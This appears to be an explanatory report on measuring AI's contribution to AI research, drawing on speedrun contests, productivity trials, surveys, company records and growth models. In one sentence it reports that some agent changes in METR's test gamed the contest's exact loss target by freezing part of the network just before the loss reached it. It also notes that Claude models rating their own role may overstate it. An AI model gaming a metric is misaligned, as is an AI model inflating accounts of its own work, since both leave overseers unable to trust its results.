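METR rated all four AI records up to March as shallow or moderate in depth, but considered four too few to show that AI systems have shallower ideas than people. The most interesting find came from Station, which discovered that the code had been ignoring one of its settings for months, a bug that people had missed. The records don't show how much people guided the AI systems or how many attempts failed. They may also understate AI's role, because a contributor who used an ordinary coding assistant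 could still appear as the sole author.

The contest continues a much longer decline in the cost of matching GPT-2. For algorithmic efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026, which appears to come from Parker Whitfill of METR. He found that training became 707 times faster on fixed hardware. Part of that speedup came from lower-precision arithmetic and better kernels, which let the same chips work faster, though people often treat all of it as a fall in compute. METR estimates that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of only 1.6–1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 over seven years. A separate analysis, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, also finds an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in the contest.

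Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the contest's starting code, gives a similar total in a comment that Willison (2026) quotes. He says the cost of training a full-sized GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 to $73, or roughly 600-fold. That figure includes cheaper hardware, so it is close to 700 partly by coincidence.

The gain had already reached about 350-fold by the start of 2025, and AI systems had written little research code until then. The 700-fold total therefore mostly reflects the baseline trend. The contest also doesn't test how improvements behave in larger models, though some do carry over. Muon, an optimiser that a contestant invented in 2024, cut the training time by 21%, and developers have since used it for models thousands of times larger.

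### What agents find in well-optimised code

In July, METR (2026) tested how far six models could improve the contest's 78th record without human help. Each run could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model use and chip time. For comparison, METR interviewed two of the most successful human contributors and estimated that each 1% gain takes people about 16 hours of work and costs roughly $2,500.

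Claude Opus 4.8 made the code about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, equivalent to 24 and 16 hours of human work. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, also seemed to speed it up, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the code again. The contest's maintainer judged that only 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. Some of the other changes exploited the contest's exact loss target, for instance by freezing part of the network just before the loss reached it.

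METR calculated the budget at which each model's gain matches the gain from spending the same money on human labour: $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These estimates are very uncertain. They would fall to $120 and $160 if people could achieve a 1% gain for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 and $9,400 if people needed $10,000. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better setup would be much cheaper but wouldn't find much larger gains. The test doesn't measure what a person and an agent could achieve together.

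Agents did better in a related contest that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimiser and a few other settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using 14,000 hours of chip time. The best agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

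People were improving the record at the same time. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the best public result when the agents started was 3,225 steps. The record fell by 295 steps, but people's own entries cut 235 steps from that starting point, so the agents led by only 60 steps, about a fifth of the total improvement. This comparison is also imperfect because the two sides may have learned from each other.

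### Anthropic's training-code task

The gains look completely different when the starting code is poor. For each new model, Anthropic runs a test in which the model receives code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. The model must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, lists the average speed-ups:

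| Model | Date | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 times |

A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. If people could keep multiplying the speed by four every four to eight hours, they would make it 52 times as fast in 11 to 23 hours. They would probably slow down as the easy changes ran out, so the true figure is likely higher.

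Anthropic warns against treating the result as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Cunningham and Shetty give an extreme example from another benchmark, where an AI system made a program 142 times faster by replacing plain Python with calls to a standard mathematics library. No frontier developer's training code has such an easy improvement left to make.

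The task is useful for comparing models because every model starts from the same code. The rise from 2.9 to 52 times shows that Claude became much better at this kind of optimisation within a year, but not that Anthropic's own training became 18 times more efficient. On the contest's code, which people had already spent about two years improving, some of the best models of mid-2026 found gains of 1% to 1.5%.

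### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty offer a model that explains how an agent can beat people on a fresh problem and still add little to a mature one. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while agents can reach only a share λ, those on the lower branches. Agents pick faster for the same money. After spending x_H on people and x_A on agents, the share of apples still on the tree is

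λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H),

where r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find apples. The expression before the plus sign covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the one after it covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose there are 200 possible improvements and agents can find 80 of them. Each year, people find half of the improvements that remain. The agents quickly find all 80 at the start.

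| End of year | Found by people alone | Found with agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| 2 | 150 | 170 | 20 |
| 3 | 175 | 185 | 10 |

Counting the improvements that AI agents discover overstates AI's contribution, because people would have found some of them anyway, and the overstatement grows with time. If agents find 80 improvements, and people would have found 40 of them within a year and 70 within three, the agents' net contribution is 40 improvements after one year and 10 after three.

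The agents put the project permanently ahead by about nine months, because the number of improvements left to find is always 40% lower than it would have been without them. But after the agents finish, people find the same fraction of the remaining improvements each year as before, so the agents cause a one-time jump rather than a lasting rise in the rate.

In this model, a developer should spend money on agents first, up to the amount

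x_A = (1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)],

and everything after that on people. If agents find apples ten times as fast per dollar and can reach 40% of them, the switch comes when they have picked five-sixths of the low ones. Running a second copy of the same agent then adds very little. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could contribute between a week and a month of professional work to a problem before they got stuck. METR's later test found less, two to three working days, although other AI systems had already picked some of the apples in that code.

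### How much to discount AI's discoveries

The discount depends on how soon people would have found the same improvements. If people found only 5% of the remaining improvements each year instead of half, they would have found 4 of the agents' 80 in the first year, and the agents' lead would be ten years instead of nine months. METR found that the human effort behind each 1% gain in the GPT-2 contest stayed about the same while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which is some evidence that people were not close to running out of ideas. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

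The evidence is mixed on whether people would soon have made the same improvements to matrix multiplication without AI. Kauers and Moosbauer beat AlphaTensor's 5×5 result within a week, so the old record would probably have been broken soon anyway. But AlphaEvolve improved on a method for 4×4 complex matrices, Strassen's, that had stood for 56 years, and nothing suggests that someone else was about to do the same. In another case, an agent tuning Karpathy's own GPT-2 training code tried about 700 changes in two days and found around 20 that together made training about 11% more efficient. Karpathy had found none of them himself, which is also evidence against heavily discounting AI's contribution for what people would soon have found anyway.

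The model also leaves out some of the ways agents help people. It assumes that people search at random, so they keep spending the same effort on easy problems after agents have solved them. Real researchers can move on to harder problems, and their discoveries then create new easy ones. A new type of network, for example, needs new kernels. The model also omits the help that agents give people with their own work.

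Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that AI research advances mostly through routine engineering, with a paradigm-changing idea only every few years. If so, most of the gains may come from ideas that are fairly easy to find. In METR's classification, shallow and moderate ideas account for a factor of 21 out of the contest's 31-fold speed-up, or almost 90% on a logarithmic scale. But many of these ideas were easy only because someone else had done the hard part. One record made training 30% faster by adopting a newly released software library, which had taken considerable expertise to build. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a similar share of progress at frontier scale to two major changes.

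Better models can also find improvements that earlier models could not. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models on the step-counting contest. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the target in 3,018 steps and Claude Fable 5 in 2,726. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of models to bring another jump, and frequent jumps would look like a steady increase in the rate of improvement. An extra 7% gain every six months, on top of what people would have found, would turn a threefold yearly improvement into a 3.4-fold one for as long as new generations kept finding more. For the process to sustain itself without people, each generation would have to improve its successor by more than its predecessor improved it. That requires enough undiscovered improvements that are only slightly too hard for current agents to find.

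## Experiments, surveys and company records on research productivity

Much of AI's help with research never appears in a list of discoveries. A coding agent can repair a script or set up an experiment, for example, so that the researcher reaches the next question sooner. The usual measure of this help is uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply a worker's output per hour. An uplift below 1 means that the tools slow people down. Estimating uplift requires an estimate of what the same people would have produced without AI, and some methods of getting one are much better than others.

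### A coin flip for every task

The most reliable method is to randomize when people use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, that they wanted to do on large open-source projects. They had worked on these projects for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

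Random assignment keeps harder tasks from systematically ending up in one group. The programmers also described each task before it was assigned, so nobody could appear more productive with AI just by splitting the same work into more tasks.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), an uplift of about 0.84. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

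Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the programmers' deep knowledge of their own projects, the size and complexity of the code, unreliable AI output, and unwritten rules that the AI had no access to.

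Several of these explanations would apply less to a new or unfamiliar project, and Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains in such projects. A script that an AI researcher writes for one experiment and then discards is more like a new project than a ten-year-old codebase with a million lines.

The 19% figure is a poor guide to current tools, which are far better, but two other results from the trial are still useful. The programmers badly misjudged how AI affected their speed, even after weeks of practice. They also wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast task time when they could use AI, so counting lines would have shown a large productivity gain even though they were working more slowly.

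### Why the second trial was harder to read

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. Together they completed over 800 tasks. Among the ten returning programmers, AI cut the time per task by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. Among the 47 new ones, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These figures correspond to uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals include zero effect.

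METR considers the results unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time for three of them by 60% and for the other seven by 5%, saving more than 20% of the total time. If the programmer leaves the three tasks that suit AI best out of a trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

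METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably worsened the selection bias. Some programmers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long a single task had taken. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

The problem gets worse as the tools become more useful, because a trial needs people willing to work without them. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each person to work either with or without AI for the whole trial, but fewer people would then agree to take part, and the estimates would be less precise.

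### One company's order to double output

Without random assignment, researchers have to find a comparison group in existing records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses unusually complete records from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging it into the product.) In data on 802 developers, the average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

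Some of this increase might have happened without AI. To account for this, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. The result could still be wrong if something else changed for only one group, for instance if the keenest developers also changed other habits in the month they adopted AI.

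At the level of AI use in April 2026, the main estimate is 1.46. Averaged over all the months since each developer started using AI, the same approach gives about 1.22. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted AI, give 1.14 and 1.18, though the 1.18 is not statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods wrongly attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to a trend common to all developers instead of to AI. They may well be right, but estimates from this one data set range from 1.14 to 2.09, depending on how much of the common trend is attributed to AI.

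Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by 44% in code the company had started since 2022. The estimate for older code was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero, which fits the slowdown METR measured on mature projects.

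Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests as before, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse merged changes any more often, but counting reversals misses defects that take months to surface.

The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Its monthly spending per developer on the coding agent Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 in nine months. At an AI laboratory, such an increase would also be an increase in the research budget.

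### From lines of code to finished software

Pull requests are a middle step in producing software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and measured AI's effect at each step from single lines to finished software. They matched every new user of an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work on their own. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a release is a version of the software that the developer packages for users.

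| What the study counts | Output with AI relative to output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

People may adopt a new tool just when they are about to be busy, which would exaggerate these effects. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two tools that contain no AI. Subscribers to a paid GitHub plan had no lasting increase in commits, while new users of Docker, a popular programming tool, had a lasting increase of 23%. Interactive agents raised commits by 109%, so the timing of adoption is unlikely to explain most of the gain. However, the averages give casual programmers as much weight as professionals. Among the most active quarter of developers, who are probably more like engineers at AI companies, interactive agents raised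 commits by only 62%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of weak links. At each step, people combine the output of the previous step, X, with their own effort, H. With equal weights on both, the result is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is close to zero, the two must be used in nearly fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

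Suppose that X and H are both 1 before AI arrives, and that AI then increases the amount of code tenfold. If people put no more effort into reviewing it, the output of reviewed changes rises to (0.5 × 10⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3), or 1.26. The equal weights are only for illustration. If those changes go through another step where human effort is also fixed, the output of that step rises to 1.10. Unlimited code would give nearly the same result, because human effort at each later step is already the constraint. Less of the gain is lost if programmers use the time they save on writing code to review more of it, or if the company automates the review as well.

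A count of releases doesn't measure their size, since a version with two new features counts the same as one with twenty. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four large app stores. Developers published more new apps from mid-2025 onwards, but total use of new apps did not rise. The data don't show whether the extra apps were mostly poor or users had not found them yet.

In AI research, the corresponding chain runs from code to experiments to findings to better models. Nobody has published a similar set of estimates for it, so a large gain in coding is weak evidence of an equal gain in algorithms.

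The two studies differ on why the effect of AI grows over time. Demirer and colleagues found that among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and they credit better models more than practice. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from that of practice. When they treated August 2025, a month with no new model, as a release month, their method showed an effect as large as for the real releases. The cause matters for future gains because those from practice should level off once everyone knows the tools, while those from better models can continue as long as the models improve.

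### Asking people about their own uplift

Surveys are cheap and can include people who would refuse to give up AI for an experiment. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast. The median answer for the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how METR phrased the question.

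An invented example shows the difference between speed and value. In a 40-hour week, a researcher spends 38 hours on ordinary work that AI doesn't help with and two hours using AI to build a chart of the results that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The same work would have taken 58 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report a speed-up of 1.45 times. But nobody would have spent 20 hours on that chart. If the chart is worth about as much as any other two hours of work, the value of the researcher's output has hardly changed.

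METR designed two of the value questions so that a careful respondent would give matching answers, but the answers still differed noticeably, which shows how hard people find it to estimate such gains. The sample is far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

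Anthropic's staff gave higher figures. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a March 2026 poll of 130 people from the company's research teams, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. According to Anthropic, the poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most cases like the chart. The company still thinks the true uplift was probably somewhat lower.

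The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how much people overestimate the uplift from AI. Its programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25, but the measured uplift was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 lowers Anthropic's figure from 4 to 2.7 and the upper end of METR's survey from 2 to 1.3. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies to other people and newer tools. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would correct much more heavily. Todd reports that Greenblatt put the true uplift from Mythos Preview at around 1.6, and that the AI Futures Project had a similar estimate.

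### METR's criticism and the upward trend

Uplift also matters for how AI companies judge risk. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR, which had also seen confidential material, kept that finding in an updated version of the review.

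The figures for Mythos Preview illustrate METR's objection that research could speed up a lot before full automation. Todd reports that only one of 18 Anthropic researchers in a separate survey thought the model could already replace an entry-level colleague. A company that asks only whether a model can replace a person may conclude that little has changed, even when its staff believe they are producing several times as much as before.

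The upward trend in these estimates is worth taking seriously even if their level is unreliable, because exaggeration by a constant factor cancels out when one estimate is divided by another. Respondents to METR's survey put the value gain from AI at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. For exaggeration alone to explain the roughly 1.5-fold increase over the first year, respondents would have to exaggerate about 1.5 times as much for 2026 as for 2025.

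The trials, which rely on recorded hours instead of impressions, also show uplift rising. It was 0.84 in the first trial and 1.22 for the returning programmers in the second, again an increase of about 1.5-fold. The match is partly luck, because the intervals are wide. But the real increase was probably larger, since programmers kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the second trial.

Anthropic's surveys of its researchers are weaker evidence of a trend. Their median estimate rose from 2 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 4 for Mythos Preview in March. As METR points out, the earlier survey had fewer than 20 respondents, so part of the increase could reflect who answered.

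### What the companies count

AI companies have the most detailed records of how their researchers work. The table lists the best-known figures, all of which the companies measured themselves.

| Record | Latest figure | What it counts | Who rated or measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Over 80%, May 2026 | Lines merged into Anthropic's codebase | Anthropic |
| Code per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level, spring 2026 | Lines merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | Anthropic |
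| Successful coding sessions | 76%, May 2026 | Anthropic's most open-ended tasks | A Claude model |
| Better next step than the researcher's | 64%, April 2026 | 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher took a detour | A Claude model |
| Research that Claude leads | 26%, August 2026 | Share of Anthropic's AI research work | Claude models |
| Automated research intern | Reached, September 2026 | Well-defined research tasks that take a person a few days | OpenAI |

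The share of code that AI writes is the most quoted figure, but it is a poor measure of uplift. An engineer who has to check and correct every line of AI-written code may be no faster than one who writes the code by hand. The share also depends on which code a company counts. Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90% or more because they count scripts and experimental code as well as code merged into the main codebase.

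Outsiders can only partly check such claims. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a count of pull requests in the public projects of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period covered, 17% of the pull requests contained traces of AI-written code. This figure doesn't rely on companies' own reports, but it is a lower bound because much AI-written code leaves no trace. For that reason, and because a company's public projects may differ from its internal ones, it doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure.

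Code per engineer is closer to a measure of output. At Anthropic, it stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code, and again in 2026 when Claude began to work alone for longer. Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In the GitHub data, 17 times as many lines of code came with 1.3 times as many releases, which suggests how much line counts can mislead.

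Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Counting this as four years of saved labour would repeat the mistake in the researcher's chart, because Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to the job for that long, though the fixes still had some value, perhaps a lot.

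Other records are meant to measure the quality of Claude's work, as judged by another copy of Claude. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, though the mix of tasks may have changed. In a test of research judgement, Claude saw a researcher's session up to the point where the researcher was about to take a detour, and suggested what to do next. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%, but Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore evidence that the models' judgement improved, but not that it was better than the researchers'.

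Anthropic has also compared people and agents on a complete research project about whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. As with the search systems that improve training code, agents did best where a computer could score the result.

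In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index that sorts its AI research by how much of the work AI does. The company emphasised the level at which Claude leads the work and people supervise. By this index, the share of work at that level grew from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude models rated the work, which allowed the company to rate far more of it than people could have, but the models may overstate their own role.

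Even if the ratings were perfect, a share of 26% could reflect very different changes in research output. Suppose that people led 100 projects in February and still lead the same 100 in August, while Claude leads 35 new ones. Claude's share is 35/135, or 26%. If the new projects are as valuable as the old ones, the laboratory's research output has grown by 35%. If they are mostly clean-up work, it has barely grown. If Claude has instead taken over 26 of the original 100 projects, the effect depends on what the people who used to lead them are doing now.

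OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The claim is based on OpenAI's own tests of what the system can do, and does not establish how much faster OpenAI's researchers now work.

### Better measurements, and what they might not settle

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics that would measure the automation of AI research more fully. Several would help separate the effect of AI tools from that of larger budgets: the number of researchers, how companies divide their computing power between uses, how researchers spend their time, and the capital share of research spending (the part spent on machines rather than people). Others concern human control over the research, such as how often AI takes part in high-stakes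 decisions and what AI systems are allowed to do.

None of these metrics is enough alone. A rising capital share, for example, could mean that AI is replacing researchers, or just that chips have become more expensive. Several metrics together are more informative. If a laboratory's algorithms start to improve twice as fast while its staff and experimental compute stay the same, and its researchers have stopped writing code and spend that time choosing experiments, AI tools are the likely cause.

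Chan, Padarath and colleagues want companies to track most of these numbers and governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. Outsiders could already estimate staff numbers and the use of computing power from public sources. Cunningham and colleagues want similar data, including how much of a company's research budget goes to people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. That share would still need to be adjusted down for advances that people would soon have made themselves.

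Better data may not bring agreement about how far and how fast AI research will be automated. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) invited researchers, forecasters and AI company staff to a workshop on the subject. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards very high degrees of automation, and the other expected slower progress and an early plateau. The camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same new evidence may fit both.

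If a trustworthy trial found an uplift of 5 for writing research code and none for choosing experiments, people who expect AI to master one research task after another would see coding as the first of many, while people who believe that human judgement limits the pace would conclude that coding was never the hard part. Toner and colleagues still want more systematic data, because public knowledge depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Repeating the same measurements every few months would help most, since the two groups disagree about what happens next. The first view would be harder to defend if AI took over more and more research tasks and the laboratories' algorithms improved no faster, and the second would be harder to defend if the pace of improvement rose steadily along with automation.

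## From researcher productivity to the rate of progress

A laboratory can't work out how much faster its algorithms are improving from its researchers' productivity gains from AI alone, even if it knows those gains exactly. Research also needs compute for experiments, which AI tools don't supply, and the remaining problems get harder as a technology advances. Economists use growth models to estimate both effects.

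### Why steady progress takes growing effort

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R research effort. The rate at which A increases is

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β).

The exponent λ is the elasticity of improvements to effort. If λ is 0.5, 1% more effort yields only 0.5% more improvement, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly good ideas run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

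g_A = R^λ × A^(−β).

If β is zero, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, the same team's percentage falls as A rises. Growth then stays constant only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which means that λ × g_R = β × g_A, where g_R is the growth rate of effort. Rearranging gives the returns to research:

g_A / g_R = λ / β.

For chip density, which grew 35% a year while the number of researchers grew 7%, the ratio is about 4.4 when both figures are converted to logarithmic growth rates. For AI algorithms, Cunningham and colleagues estimate a ratio of about 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled every year. If λ and β were both 1 and effort suddenly stopped growing, efficiency would rise 4.3-fold over the next three years instead of 27-fold.

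The table below uses the same values, except that staff and experimental compute keep growing, so research effort triples every year without AI. In the third column, AI tools double research effort once, at the start. In the last column, they multiply it by a factor that starts at 1 and doubles every year.

| Year | Efficiency without AI tools | Effort doubled once | Effort doubled again every year |
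|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 17 | 22 |
| 3 | 27 | 53 | 133 |

With the single doubling, efficiency grows 5-fold in the first year, 3.4-fold in the second and 3.1-fold in the third. Growth returns to its old rate because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, but efficiency remains twice as high as it would have been on the old trend. If the effect of the tools keeps doubling, growth rises towards 6-fold a year and stays there. Growth therefore stays above its old rate only if the effect of the tools keeps increasing.

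### Converting an uplift into a speed-up

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a simple conversion:

speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Labour here means how fast people work. A value of 4 is as good as having every employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. Hiring four times as many people would help much less. Compute means experimental compute. If it stays the same, a fourfold increase in labour makes algorithms improve 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Redwood Research attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast.

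By the same method, the estimated uplift of 1.6 that Todd reported for Claude Mythos Preview becomes a speed-up of about 1.2. Raising each uplift to a single exponent of 0.39 gives almost the same results, since 1.6^0.39 is 1.2 and 4^0.39 is 1.7. This explains how Anthropic could report a fourfold gain in its researchers' productivity and still estimate that overall progress sped up by less than a factor of two.

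But Anthropic's own conversion must give a much smaller speedup. The company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. If that means a 40-fold uplift, the exponent is only 0.19, and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by 1.3 times. Redwood Research is very sceptical of this estimate and thinks an uplift of about 5 would be enough. It also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would mean a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by 1.3 to 2.1 times. Anthropic has not published its method, so outsiders can't tell whether it expects stronger bottlenecks or just gives its survey little weight.

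The conversion can also start from records instead of surveys, as Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, does with the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer at Anthropic. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding, which gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. With Redwood Research's exponent, algorithms would then improve about 1.8 times as fast.

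This uplift hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers who can code faster shift their time to other tasks, so to produce eight times as much code they must have become far more than eight times faster at coding. For an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, Kwa calculates a 23-fold gain in coding speed but an uplift of 2.75, almost the same as before.

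This argument works only if the new code is worth as much as the old. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software development on GitHub. With that value, Kwa's equations imply that Anthropic's researchers code about 270 times as fast as before and spend 1.5% of their time coding. That is hard to believe, and it is more likely that many of the extra lines are worth little. Kwa shows that if AI-written code is 1.83 times as long as human code for the same purpose, the uplift falls to about 2. His central estimate is 2.5, and he notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

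### What a constant exponent assumes

With a fixed exponent, every doubling of labour speeds up research by the same percentage, however little compute each researcher has. This assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. If the elasticity is lower, compute becomes the constraint as labour grows. The table shows the speed-up of overall progress for three elasticities, keeping Redwood Research's other assumptions.

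| Uplift | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 40 | 5.4 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |

The columns differ little at an uplift of 1.6, but at 40 they range from AI barely changing the pace of research to AI transforming it. Measurements of today's modest speed-ups therefore can't show which column is right.

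The exponent may also change as AI improves. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), traces AI's effect on a field to the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. A constant exponent combines these into one number. If the next models take over tasks that only people can do today, an exponent fitted to current tools will underestimate their effect.

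As a check, the conversion can also run backwards, from speed-up to uplift. The AI Futures Project estimated that AI itself sped up progress at Anthropic by about 1.7 times in October 2026. On Redwood Research's assumptions, that would require an uplift of about 3.7, while Redwood's own guess of the uplift from Mythos Preview was about 1.55. AI tools may have become much more useful in the meantime, but the 1.7 may also be too high, or labour may matter more than the formula assumes.

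The effect of larger compute budgets should be separated from the effect of AI tools. Kwa calculates that if experimental compute grew eightfold in two years and the uplift reached 3.5, AI research would go 5.1 times as fast, with compute contributing a factor of 2.5 and AI tools a factor of 2. But in Charles Jones's model, research effort has to keep growing just to maintain the old rate of progress. Much of the gain from compute would go towards solving harder problems, as it did before AI tools existed.

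### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

So far, the model has treated the uplift as an outside input. In reality, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. Acceleration is self-sustaining if this loop keeps raising the growth rate while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed.

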